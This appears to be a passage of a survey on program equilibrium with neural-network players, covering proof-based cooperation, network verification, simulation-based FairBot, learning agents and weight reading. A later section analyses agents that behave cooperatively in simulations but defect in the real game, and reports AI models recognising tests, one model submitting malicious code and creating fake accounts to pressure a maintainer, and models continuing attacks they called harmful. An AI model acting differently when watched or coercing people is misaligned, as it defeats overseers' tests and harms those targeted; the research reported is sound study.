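DUPOC can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own, so an extra space doesn't prevent cooperation. It also cooperates with a program that follows a different rule, cooperating when it proves that "if I cooperate, my opponent does too". Another version of DUPOC works for programs that randomise, as a network does when software samples its action. This version cooperates with probability $q$ if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. When two copies play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least $2q - 1$, which is 0.8 when $q$ is 0.9.

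### From code to networks

Critch and colleagues' results do not depend on a particular programming language. The proof system must be able to describe any computation, and a network with fixed weights and fixed rounding rules is a computation, so DUPOC can in principle play against a network. Cooper and colleagues doubt that this helps in practice. When the opponent is hard to interpret, as a large neural network is, they write that "it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about its output".

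This difficulty differs from the one described by Rice's theorem, which says that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour. That is partly because a program may run forever. A simple layered network performs a fixed number of operations and stops, and its inputs have finite precision, so a checker could in principle try every input. For a network with 600 inputs, each either 0 or 1, that means $2^{600}$ cases, or about $4 \times 10^{180}$, which is too many to check without shortcuts. The same is true of a language model with a maximum reply length. Rice's theorem applies again if the software around the network can loop without limit.

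Proving what a network does on a single given input is much easier, because writing out the calculation is enough. For the miniature Atari network, the calculation takes about 20,000 multiplications, which would fill perhaps a million characters. For a language model with 70 billion weights and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it takes roughly 70 trillion multiplications before the first word of the reply.

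DUPOC as written could find neither proof, because it tries texts in alphabetical order, and with 100 printable characters there are $10^{20}$ texts of just ten characters. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, and that a search that happened to try the right proof first would end in a fraction of a second. An opponent who wants to cooperate could supply the proof along with the program, so that DUPOC would only have to check it.

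If one written-out calculation is enough to prove what the opponent's program will do, a player may as well run the program. A proof is more useful when the player does not know the opponent's whole input, for instance because part of the prompt is private, or when the player wants one guarantee that covers many inputs.

### How network verifiers work

Engineers have built tools that give such guarantees, mainly for aircraft, vehicles and other systems where errors are dangerous. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the task. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a property $\psi$, the verifier must show that

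$$\psi(f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

or find an input for which it fails.

Most of these tools were developed for networks whose hidden units replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. Each unit is either active, passing its sum on, or inactive, outputting zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out. Two layers of 32 units can have up to about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations.

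Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, which cooperates whenever the following score is positive:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x + 0.2$$

The method that needs the least computation tracks a range for each term. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and $-x$ lies between −1 and 1, so the score is at least −0.8. This bound doesn't settle whether the network always cooperates, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$. Linear bounds account for this dependence. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is never less than $x$, the score is at least 0.2, and the network always cooperates. A case split gives the same result. If $x$ is zero or more, the score is exactly 0.2, and if $x$ is negative, the score is $0.2 - x$, which is larger.

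In bigger networks, linear bounds are often too loose. The verifier then splits a case in two, for example one where a unit is active and one where it is inactive, and calculates new bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. Methods that stop after the first bounds are faster but may return "unknown".

Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit *Reluplex* (2017) with proving that verifying what a ReLU network will do is NP-complete. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, because a network's weights can encode a logic puzzle. A hostile author could submit a network that cooperates unless its input solves a hidden puzzle, and a verifier would have to solve the puzzle or show that it has no solution.

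### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools compete each year in VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists results for 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

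These are some of the networks and questions from 2026:

| Network | Number of weights | What the verifier must show |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a region |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | The advice is right for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
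| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, since proving how a huge network responds to a change in one pixel can be easier than proving how a small network responds to changes in every pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The researchers who proposed vision transformers for verification had to cut them down to two or three layers.

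DUPOC must find a proof short enough to fit its limit, so a verifier's verdict is not enough. A proof that a property holds everywhere usually records every case split, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of units. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) count only a handful of verifiers that produce proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

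Trusting the verifier's verdict instead would weaken the guarantee against exploitation, because that guarantee depends on the verifier being sound. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic, while the network that plays the game uses rounded numbers, so their proofs may not hold for that network when its scores are nearly tied.

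### "Cooperates when given my program"

Most of the competition's questions about images concern local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. This is a poor match for program games, where closeness means little because two programs can differ by one word and do opposite things. A player wants to know whether a network cooperates when given a particular program, perhaps along with private text that could be anything.

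*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about which earlier words GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, attends to most. The guarantees cover small shifts in the numbers that represent each token, but these shifts reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the guarantees do not cover even a single changed word. At 355 million weights, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. Beyond the first layer, the guarantees also depend on an error term that a strict prover could not accept, because Zhang and colleagues estimate it by sampling and then enlarge it by a safety factor.

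The sentence classifier in the table avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the verification. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers. A proof that the small network cooperates would not cover mistakes in the model that reads the opponent's program.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a game needs. It calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's reply to one given prompt has some property. Tests covered models with 4 to 70 billion weights. The method builds a tree of possible replies and always expands the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the prompt contains player 1's program and asks for a one-word answer. If "cooperate" has probability 0.7, "defect" has 0.2 and unexplored replies share the remaining 0.1, then the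 model cooperates with probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The randomised version of DUPOC could use such a bound.

The bounds are tight only if a few replies hold most of the probability. If a model writes a page of reasoning before choosing, there are so many possible pages that each has almost no probability. For such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and calculate bounds on the answer that follows each sample, which gives no guarantee about reasoning they didn't sample. The bounds also hold for only one prompt, so they don't apply if the opponent's user has added a private instruction.

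These tools also cannot replace the prover inside DUPOC when two such programs meet. Löb's argument needs a system that can reason about proofs, including those the opponent might find. Network verifiers handle statements about the inputs and outputs of networks, and BEAVER handles the replies of a language model. A program that combines BEAVER with a rule for acting on its bounds is neither a network nor a language model, so two copies of it could not analyse each other. The competition's new specification language does, however, allow one question to involve several networks.

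### Small networks written to pass a proof

Authors can also design networks to be easy to check. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small networks without training. Each model received a formal description of a task, the required property and the shape of the network. Along with the weights, it listed 5 to 20 situations and the action it intended the network to take in each, which let software catch many arithmetic errors. In an optional second step, the model corrected the network after seeing where its actions were not optimal.

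Storm, a model checker, then calculated the probability that the network would meet the requirement, to within a tiny numerical error. Unlike the verifiers above, Storm follows the network through every state it can reach, recording the network's action and the chance of each next state. If the result fell short, the language model received it as feedback and edited the weights.

The networks had either one hidden layer of 16 units or two layers of 32. The tasks, which had between 17 and 14,551 states, were crossing a slippery grid, driving a taxi with limited fuel, and trading in a simple stock market. All 18 runs reached the best possible probability of success on the first attempt. A harder requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs eventually met it. In one run, the correction step raised the share of optimal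 actions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of repair using feedback from Storm fixed this.

Storm's result applies only to the stated requirement. Gross took the six networks written for two taxi jobs, all of which had perfect results on two, and checked them on three. Four always succeeded and two never did. Similarly, a network proven to cooperate with one program could fail to cooperate with another.

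The method suits repeated games better than one-shot program games. A network that plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remembers the last seven rounds faces $4^7 = 16{,}384$ possible histories, about as many as the 16,496 states in the three-job taxi task. In a one-shot program game, the network's input is the opponent's program, and there are far too many possible programs to check one by one unless the players must choose from a short list.

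### What opaque opponents receive

DUPOC defects when its proof search fails, so it defects against any network it cannot analyse, whatever that network does. Each player gets 1 if the network also defects, but if the network cooperates, the player who submitted it gets 0 and DUPOC's player gets 5. A player who submits an opaque network therefore has no reason to make it cooperate with DUPOC. If every opponent is opaque, DUPOC makes the same moves as DefectBot but also uses compute on the searches. CUPOD, by contrast, cooperates with every opponent it cannot analyse, including an opaque network that always defects.

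A program that DUPOC can prove cooperative gets 3 instead of 1 against it. Critch and colleagues describe this as a reward for "legible cooperation", and point out that cooperative programs with tangled code do not receive it. If a quarter of all opponents run DUPOC and the rest play the same whether or not a program is legible, an author gains an average of 0.5 per game by making a program legible. This is worth doing if the change otherwise lowers the program's average payoff by less than 0.5 per game.

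The author may be able to keep the opaque network by wrapping it in a short program that first searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and consults the network only if it does not. When this program meets DUPOC, Löb's argument still applies, and both cooperate without anyone analysing or running the network.

The network still affects play against other opponents. Suppose both players submit this wrapped program, and player 1 then switches to DefectBot. No proof of cooperation exists, so player 2's network determines player 2's move. If it cooperates with probability $p$, player 1 expects $5p + (1 - p) = 1 + 4p$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is more than one half. The two wrapped programs are therefore an equilibrium only if no defecting program can get the network to cooperate more than half the time.

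## Deciding by running the other agent

A player who cannot prove anything about a neural network can still run it and see what it does. The obvious program runs the opponent's program and takes the same action. This works against a program that never runs other programs, but two copies of this program would run each other forever.

The ε-grounded FairBot (below, simply FairBot) avoids this by sometimes cooperating without looking:

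1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with FairBot's own text as its input.
3. Take the same action as the opponent's program took in that run.

Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

FairBot only needs to run the opponent on an input it chooses. The opponent can be ten lines of Python or a network with a hundred billion weights, and nobody has to understand how it works. Cooper and colleagues count this as an advantage over proof-based programs. FairBot also responds the same way to programs that behave identically, so adding a space to the code or reordering the hidden units in a layer makes no difference. A single run is enough even if the network samples its action. If the network cooperates with probability 0.6, so does the run, and FairBot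 copies the result.

The player doesn't need to have the opponent's weights either. The opponent could keep its weights and prompt private and run them at the player's request, as providers of hosted models do. The player would then have to trust, or check, that the same program plays the game.

### Two copies with ε = 0.05

Suppose both players submit FairBot with ε = 0.05. Player 1's copy cooperates at once 5% of the time. Otherwise it runs player 2's copy, which also cooperates at once 5% of the time and otherwise runs player 1's copy, and so on. Eventually one of these runs cooperates at once. The run that started it then cooperates too, as does each earlier run, back to player 1's actual move. Both copies therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 3.

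With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each run has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last, so a decision takes $1/\varepsilon = 20$ runs on average, counting the first. About half of all decisions finish within 14 runs, and about 1 in 100 takes more than 90.

Against DefectBot, FairBot needs at most one run of the opponent. It cooperates only in the 5% case, so the defector's average payoff is

$$5\varepsilon + 1(1 - \varepsilon) = 1 + 4\varepsilon = 1.2,$$

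compared with 3 for submitting FairBot. FairBot's player gets 0.95, slightly less than the 1 that DefectBot would have guaranteed.

### The best reply to FairBot

An opponent might hope to do better by defecting only some of the time. Suppose its program cooperates with probability $q$ in every run. FairBot then cooperates with probability $c = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$. The simulated run and the real one use separate random draws, so the two players' actions are independent, and the opponent expects

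$$3qc + 5(1-q)c + (1-q)(1-c) = 1 + 4\varepsilon + (3 - 5\varepsilon)q - (1-\varepsilon)q^2.$$

With ε = 0.05, this gives 1.2 for always defecting, 2.91 for cooperating 90% of the time and 3 for always cooperating. The slope of the formula at $q = 1$ is $1 - 3\varepsilon$. As long as ε is at most 1/3, the payoff rises all the way to $q = 1$, so full cooperation is the best reply. When ε is larger, an opponent does better by defecting some of the time. For example, against a FairBot with ε = 0.5, an opponent that cooperates half the time gets 3.125, compared with 3 for always cooperating.

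The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a game in which defecting on a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5.

The same note proves that FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other, although FairBot runs its opponent and DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. PrudentBot, another proof-based program, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, to avoid cooperating with programs that cooperate unconditionally. FairBot with ε = 0.05 defects against DefectBot only 95% of the time. PrudentBot cooperates with it if the probability of defection it requires is 95% or lower, and defects otherwise.

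FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which earns 3 where defecting would earn 5. Oesterheld is not sure how bad this is. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), he describes an opponent who picks a program at random from a list. The first program always cooperates. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A player who defects against the first program may be inside a simulation run by the second, which will then defect against that player.

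### Choosing ε

A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the chains of simulations longer:

| ε | Average runs per decision | Runs that cover 99% of decisions | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 90 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 21 | 1.80 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 12 | 2.33 |

The runs take almost no compute when both programs are a few lines of code, but a lot when each program is a language model that runs its opponent as one step in a longer deliberation. At 5,000 tokens per run, a chain of 20 runs takes 100,000 tokens.

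In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests a shortcut for two FairBots. A program that recognises the other as a FairBot could cooperate without running it, because each run in the chain would only return cooperation to the one before. This requires readable code, so it wouldn't help with a network that had learned to behave like FairBot.

Players may also want to cap the length of a chain, and then they have to decide whether an unfinished chain counts as cooperation or defection. If it counts as cooperation and the real game has a longer time limit, an opponent can write a program that stalls until the simulation hits the cap and then defects in the real game. Counting it as defection is safer. With a cap of 90 runs and ε = 0.05, each of two FairBots would then defect by mistake about 1% of the time.

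### Agents that learn to predict each other

Networks get their behaviour from training, and training might never arrive at anything like FairBot. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied this with very small learning agents. Each agent's policy has three parts:

- $p$, the probability that it predicts the opponent's action before choosing its own;
- $v$, its default action probabilities, which it uses when it doesn't predict;
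- $M$, a response matrix, in which each column gives its action probabilities after one predicted action of the opponent.

FairBot with ε = 0.05 has $p = 0.95$, cooperates by default, and has a matrix that copies the predicted action. Hutter caps $p$ at 0.999 so that chains of predictions always end.

The agents don't have to run each other, because a formula gives the result of all the possible chains. For agents A and B, the probabilities of A's actions are

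$$w_A = (I - p_A p_B M_A M_B)^{-1}\big[(1-p_A)v_A + p_A(1-p_B)M_A v_B\big],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The square brackets contain the two shortest chains: either A acts by default, or A predicts B and B acts by default. The inverse matrix adds all the longer chains. For two FairBots with ε = 0.05, the bracket gives cooperation a weight of 0.0975, the inverse divides this by $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, and the probability of cooperating is 1.

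With two actions, a policy consists of four probabilities. Hutter started them all near one half and let the agents adjust them after each one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0. Naive learners, which treat the opponent's probabilities as fixed and adjust their own to raise their payoff, ended up always defecting.

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, takes into account that the opponent is learning too. Agent A adjusts its numbers $\theta_A$ to raise

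$$V_A\big(\theta_A,\ \theta_B + \eta \nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A, \theta_B)\big),$$

which is A's payoff after the step that B is about to take to raise its own payoff $V_B$. The number $\eta$ is the size of the step that A expects. A's policy now matters in a second way, because it affects the direction in which B learns. If A responds to predicted cooperation by cooperating, B's next step will be toward cooperation. A related method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), reduces the weight of this second effect where necessary to keep the learning stable.

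Both methods led to cooperation. When $\eta$ was about three times the size of the steps the agents actually took, mutual cooperation was almost certain after 1,000 steps, and two LOLA learners averaged 29.79 out of a possible 30. When they expected much larger steps, with $\eta$ at 30 times the actual size, the average fell to 23.89.

The learned policies resembled FairBot without matching it. Both agents nearly always cooperated after predicting cooperation. Typically, though, one agent often defected when acting by default, while the other predicted less often and sometimes cooperated even after predicting defection. The first agent received a slightly higher payoff.

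Naive learners that started close to FairBot cooperated for a few hundred steps, but then cooperation declined. Against an opponent that is almost FairBot but makes occasional mistakes, cooperating unconditionally earns slightly more than copying, because copying turns a mistake into a chain of retaliation. Each agent therefore predicted less often, which gave the other less reason to cooperate. LOLA learners with the same start kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps. Two exact FairBots are a program equilibrium, but a player who switches to unconditional cooperation still gets 3, so a learner loses nothing by drifting that way.

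Hutter also tested chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Both get 30 if both swerve and −30 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Naive learners settled into one of these two equilibria, averaging 20. A LOLA learner with $\eta = 3$ exploited one with $\eta = 1$, averaging 33.00 against 9.80. But if both players choose $\eta = 3$ to gain this advantage, they average only 21.17. With simplified versions of LOLA and SOS and a large $\eta$, both agents usually went straight, because each calculated as if the other were about to swerve.

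These agents, with four adjustable numbers each, are far simpler than a neural network that plays from raw text. LOLA also requires access to the opponent's numbers and payoffs. The experiments show that gradient-based learning can find policies like FairBot, but that the ordinary kind, which treats the opponent as fixed, does not.

### Three or more players

With three players, FairBot would have to run both of the others. At ε = 0.05, each run would start 1.9 new runs on average, so the tree of simulations usually grows forever. Cooper and colleagues show that it finishes with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 5%.

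Running just one of the other players, chosen at random, avoids the explosion and works in some games. In other games, it leaves a player unsure whom to punish. If player 1 runs player 2's program and sees it defect, player 2 may have cheated, or may have been punishing player 3 for cheating.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems with a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs share. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. The count is 2, so each program does the following:

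1. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the list starting from 0.03. These runs count no earlier rounds and act immediately.
2. It runs every program again on the list starting from 0.31. These runs count one earlier round, reproduce it and respond to it.
3. It chooses its own action in the light of both rounds.

The programs can now detect who defected first and use strategies that depend on a longer history, whereas FairBot uses only one action of its opponent. A simulated program cannot determine from the list that it is in a simulation, because the list continues without end wherever it starts. This is similar to a repeated game in which the players don't know whether the current round is the last.

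A naive implementation repeats the same runs so often that its average running time is infinite when ε is small. Storing and reusing each result solves the problem. With three players and ε = 0.05, there are on average 19 earlier rounds with three different runs each, or 57 runs in all.

A folk theorem also holds for these programs when they share random numbers. If ε is small enough, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. These include nearly all the payoffs that players can reach by matching texts, as well as payoffs from coordinating by a shared coin flip.

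The theorem fails without a shared list. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. Pirate 1 can defect and take 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Since the others can limit pirate 1 to 9, full cooperation should be possible.

But suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and decides this with a random number that stays the same in every round of a simulation. Pirates 2 and 3 run their simulations with their own random numbers. Each of them sees the defection 3/4 of the time, but not necessarily at the same time as the other. Both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of cases, so pirate 1 expects

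$$\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 14 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 10\right) = 10.75,$$

which is better than 10. If they respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that rely only on running each other can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness, as long as none of them can punish by refusing to finish. The folk theorem does hold without a shared list if each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do.

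Private randomness can also cause problems between two players. In another of their games, player 1 has \$3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then receives double, \$6. Player 2 can return \$4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if it returns \$4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability $g$, player 2's expected payoff in dollars is $(1-g)(2+4g)$. This is 2 if the program always returns \$4, but 2.25 when $g$ is 1/4. Cooper and colleagues have player 1 run the program twice and send the money only if both runs return \$4. Player 2's expected payoff is then $(1-g)^2(2+4g)$, which is never more than 2. Running the program twice is safe here because player 2's program doesn't run anything itself.

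### Controlling a language model's randomness

Two-player FairBots can run a language model with fresh random draws each time. Programs that use a shared list need much more control over the draws, because each program determines which random numbers the others receive.

A language model would have to take all its randomness from the list. Sampling software can do this by using the listed numbers to pick each token, as Token-DiFR does with a shared seed. The rest of the calculation would have to be exactly repeatable, or a stored result could not replace a new run. Exact repeatability is also needed when a player checks a disclosed program by looking for an exact match.

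Tools also add randomness. Search results change from hour to hour, clocks advance, and any other model the agent consults samples its own tokens. The program running the simulation would have to control these inputs too, for example by recording the tools' replies and replaying them.

Cooper and colleagues' programs also need to detect private randomness. When a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the program that started the simulation receives a marker instead of an action and can punish in response. In ordinary code, detecting these reads means monitoring one region of memory. A player cannot monitor memory on someone else's server, though hardware attestation could show that the serving software has no other source of random numbers.

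Much of this is easier if ordinary code handles the list and the simulations, and calls the language model only to choose an action given the history of imaginary rounds. The organiser must still draw the list after the players have submitted their programs. A player who knew the list in advance could write a program that defects when it receives the full list and cooperates when it receives a shortened one, so that it cooperates in every simulation and defects in the game.

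### Telling a simulation from the game

The same trick works against FairBot if an agent has any other way of recognising simulations. Suppose an agent defects with probability $b$ in the real game and with probability $a$ in a simulation. FairBot cooperates with probability $c = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)a$, and the agent expects

$$3(1-b)c + 5bc + b(1-c) = (3+b)c + b.$$

This exceeds the 3 from honest cooperation when

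$$2b > (1-\varepsilon)\,a\,(3+b).$$

This condition is a new calculation with the standard payoffs, not a published result. If the agent can't tell the difference, $a$ equals $b$ and the condition fails whenever ε is at most 1/3, which agrees with the earlier limit.

An agent that can always tell a simulation from the game cooperates in every simulation and defects in the game. It gets 5 every time, and FairBot's player gets 0, which is worse than the 0.95 FairBot gets against an open defector. An agent can also gain from defecting when its recognition is poor. With ε = 0.05, an agent that always defects in the game does better than one that always cooperates, as long as it defects in fewer than 53% of simulations. An agent that correctly identifies the game 60% of the time and a simulation 65% of the time, and defects whenever it thinks the game is real, does roughly as well as one that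 always cooperates.

Running the opponent more often helps against agents that don't always recognize when they are being simulated. If FairBot ran its opponent ten times and cooperated only when the opponent cooperated in every run, an agent that always defects in the game would gain only if it defected in fewer than about 7% of simulations. But an agent that always recognizes simulations would still pass all ten, and if both agents ran each other ten times at each step, the simulations would never finish.

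Agents can also make the opposite mistake. For example, an agent might always cooperate in the game but defect in half of all simulations because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. FairBot then cooperates with it only 52.5% of the time, and the agent averages about 1.58 instead of 3.

An agent might notice differences between a simulation and the real game, such as a missing private prompt for the opponent, implausible results from a tool, or the lack of an internet connection. If the decision is a single word, the organiser can run every simulation and the real decision in identical sealed environments, much as Tennenholtz's shared computer would. This is harder when an agent works for hours with outside systems, because a simulation must not affect those systems and someone has to fake their replies.

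### What current models recognise

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, its Mythos model privately considered whether it was being tested. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with great autonomy.

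Agents can also mistake reality for a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines how alignment failures contributed to an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

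The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model had called the maintainer a simulated character, often on invalid grounds. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Operators can also give an agent false information. Anthropic describes four incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

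Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, with another AI model producing the results of their actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other six. Many runs included both claims that the outside services were real and claims that they were simulated, so a model's view could change during a run.

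These figures don't determine $a$ or $b$, because a model can suspect a simulation without acting differently. A comparison between Anthropic's models comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the later models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Similarly, a player who simulates an opponent and sees it cooperate can't tell whether the opponent is cooperative or has recognised the simulation.

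Searching the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion is an unreliable check. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified it as an alignment test.

Asking an agent what it would do is no substitute for running it either. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation and compared what seven models said about the attack with what they did. Six of them frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. In a program game, an agent could likewise make a sincere-sounding promise to cooperate when questioned, then defect when it reaches the same decision in the middle of a long task.

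## Reading a strategy from weights

A network's weights and architecture determine what it does with every input, including inputs nobody has tried. A simulation shows only what the opponent does in one run, and an opponent that detects the simulation may act differently in the game. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't simply train a model that takes in weights and returns an interpretation.

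### What a reader has to find out

Even a tiny network can behave in a way that takes a lot of testing to discover. Take a network with one hidden unit that plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $d_t$ be 1 if the opponent defected in the previous round and 0 otherwise. In each round the unit computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_t + w\,h_{t-1}),$$

and the network defects if $h_t$ is above 0.5. With $w = 0$, the unit remembers only the last round, so the network plays tit for tat. With $w = 1$, it never forgets a defection, and the network defects for the rest of the game, a strategy that game theorists call grim. With $w = 0.95$, the memory fades by 5% each round. After a single defection, the network defects for 14 rounds and then cooperates again.

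A player could try every sequence of up to 14 opponent moves, 32,767 in all, without seeing any difference between $w = 0.95$ and $w = 1$. Reading $w$ directly would show the difference immediately. In a larger network, though, the same rule may be spread over thousands of weights.

In a one-shot program game, the reader has to work out what the network does when given the player's own program as input, possibly alongside private text. Text comparison, proofs and simulation each fail for some opponents, so cooperation with a large, unfamiliar network depends on interpretability.

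The reader doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a player's program cooperates whenever its reader concludes that the opponent is a cooperator. Let $m$ be the chance that the reader misses a disguised defector, and $f$ the chance that it raises a false alarm about a genuine cooperator. With the standard payoffs, a disguised defector expects $5m + (1-m) = 1 + 4m$. Two honest players whose readers make independent mistakes each expect

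$$3(1-f)^2 + 5f(1-f) + f^2 = 3 - f - f^2.$$

Honesty therefore gives a higher payoff than disguise when $4m < 2 - f - f^2$. This is a new calculation, not a published result. If the reader never raises false alarms, it can miss almost half of the defectors and disguise will still give the lower payoff.

A program equilibrium has to hold against every program the opponent could submit, so $m$ is the miss rate for the best-disguised defector, not the average over existing networks. A reader that does well on ordinary networks may do much worse on one designed to mislead it.

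### Recovering a strategy from 1,218 weights

The best results so far come from networks small enough to check exactly. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mid-size open model, networks that play repeated games. The model had one reply per question and no tools, so it couldn't run the networks.

Each player has two actions in each game. In every round, the network receives the opponent's last action and a signal that marks the first round. The network is recurrent, meaning that the values of its 32 hidden units feed back into those units in the next round. This feedback is its only memory. Of the network's 1,218 weights, 1,024 connect the hidden units to each other.

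Every network implements a state machine, which is a list of states with an action for each and a rule for moving between them. Tit for tat has two states, one that cooperates and one that defects, and the opponent's last move determines which comes next. Crayton produced the weights in three ways:

- In the canonical version, a compiler translates the state machine into weights by a fixed recipe, so the states are visible in the numbers.
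- The obfuscated version computes the same function, but with the hidden units reordered, rescaled and padded.
- The trained version comes from gradient descent on examples of the state machine's play.

In one task, the model had to report the network's action after each of 15 histories (the empty history and every sequence of one to three opponent moves). A reply counted as a success only if all 15 actions were right, which random guessing would achieve once in 32,768 tries. The model succeeded in all 21 replies on canonical weights and 13 of 15 on obfuscated weights, or 34 of 36 overall. Both failures were on the same network, and in both the model listed the correct actions shifted by one position.

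Memory of famous strategies can't explain this, because some of the networks implemented randomly generated machines with no name, and the model got 10 of those 12 tables exactly right. It was worse at naming the strategy, which was optional, and got 30 of 36 correct.

A harder task was to recover the whole state machine. Crayton compared each submitted machine with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, and 62 of 66 replies agreed on all of them. Agreement over ten rounds could still be a coincidence, as the network with $w = 0.95$ shows, so Crayton also compared each submitted machine with the smallest machine that implements the target strategy. Here 61 replies matched exactly, except for the numbering of states. In the one substantive failure, the model used 36 states to describe a two-state strategy.

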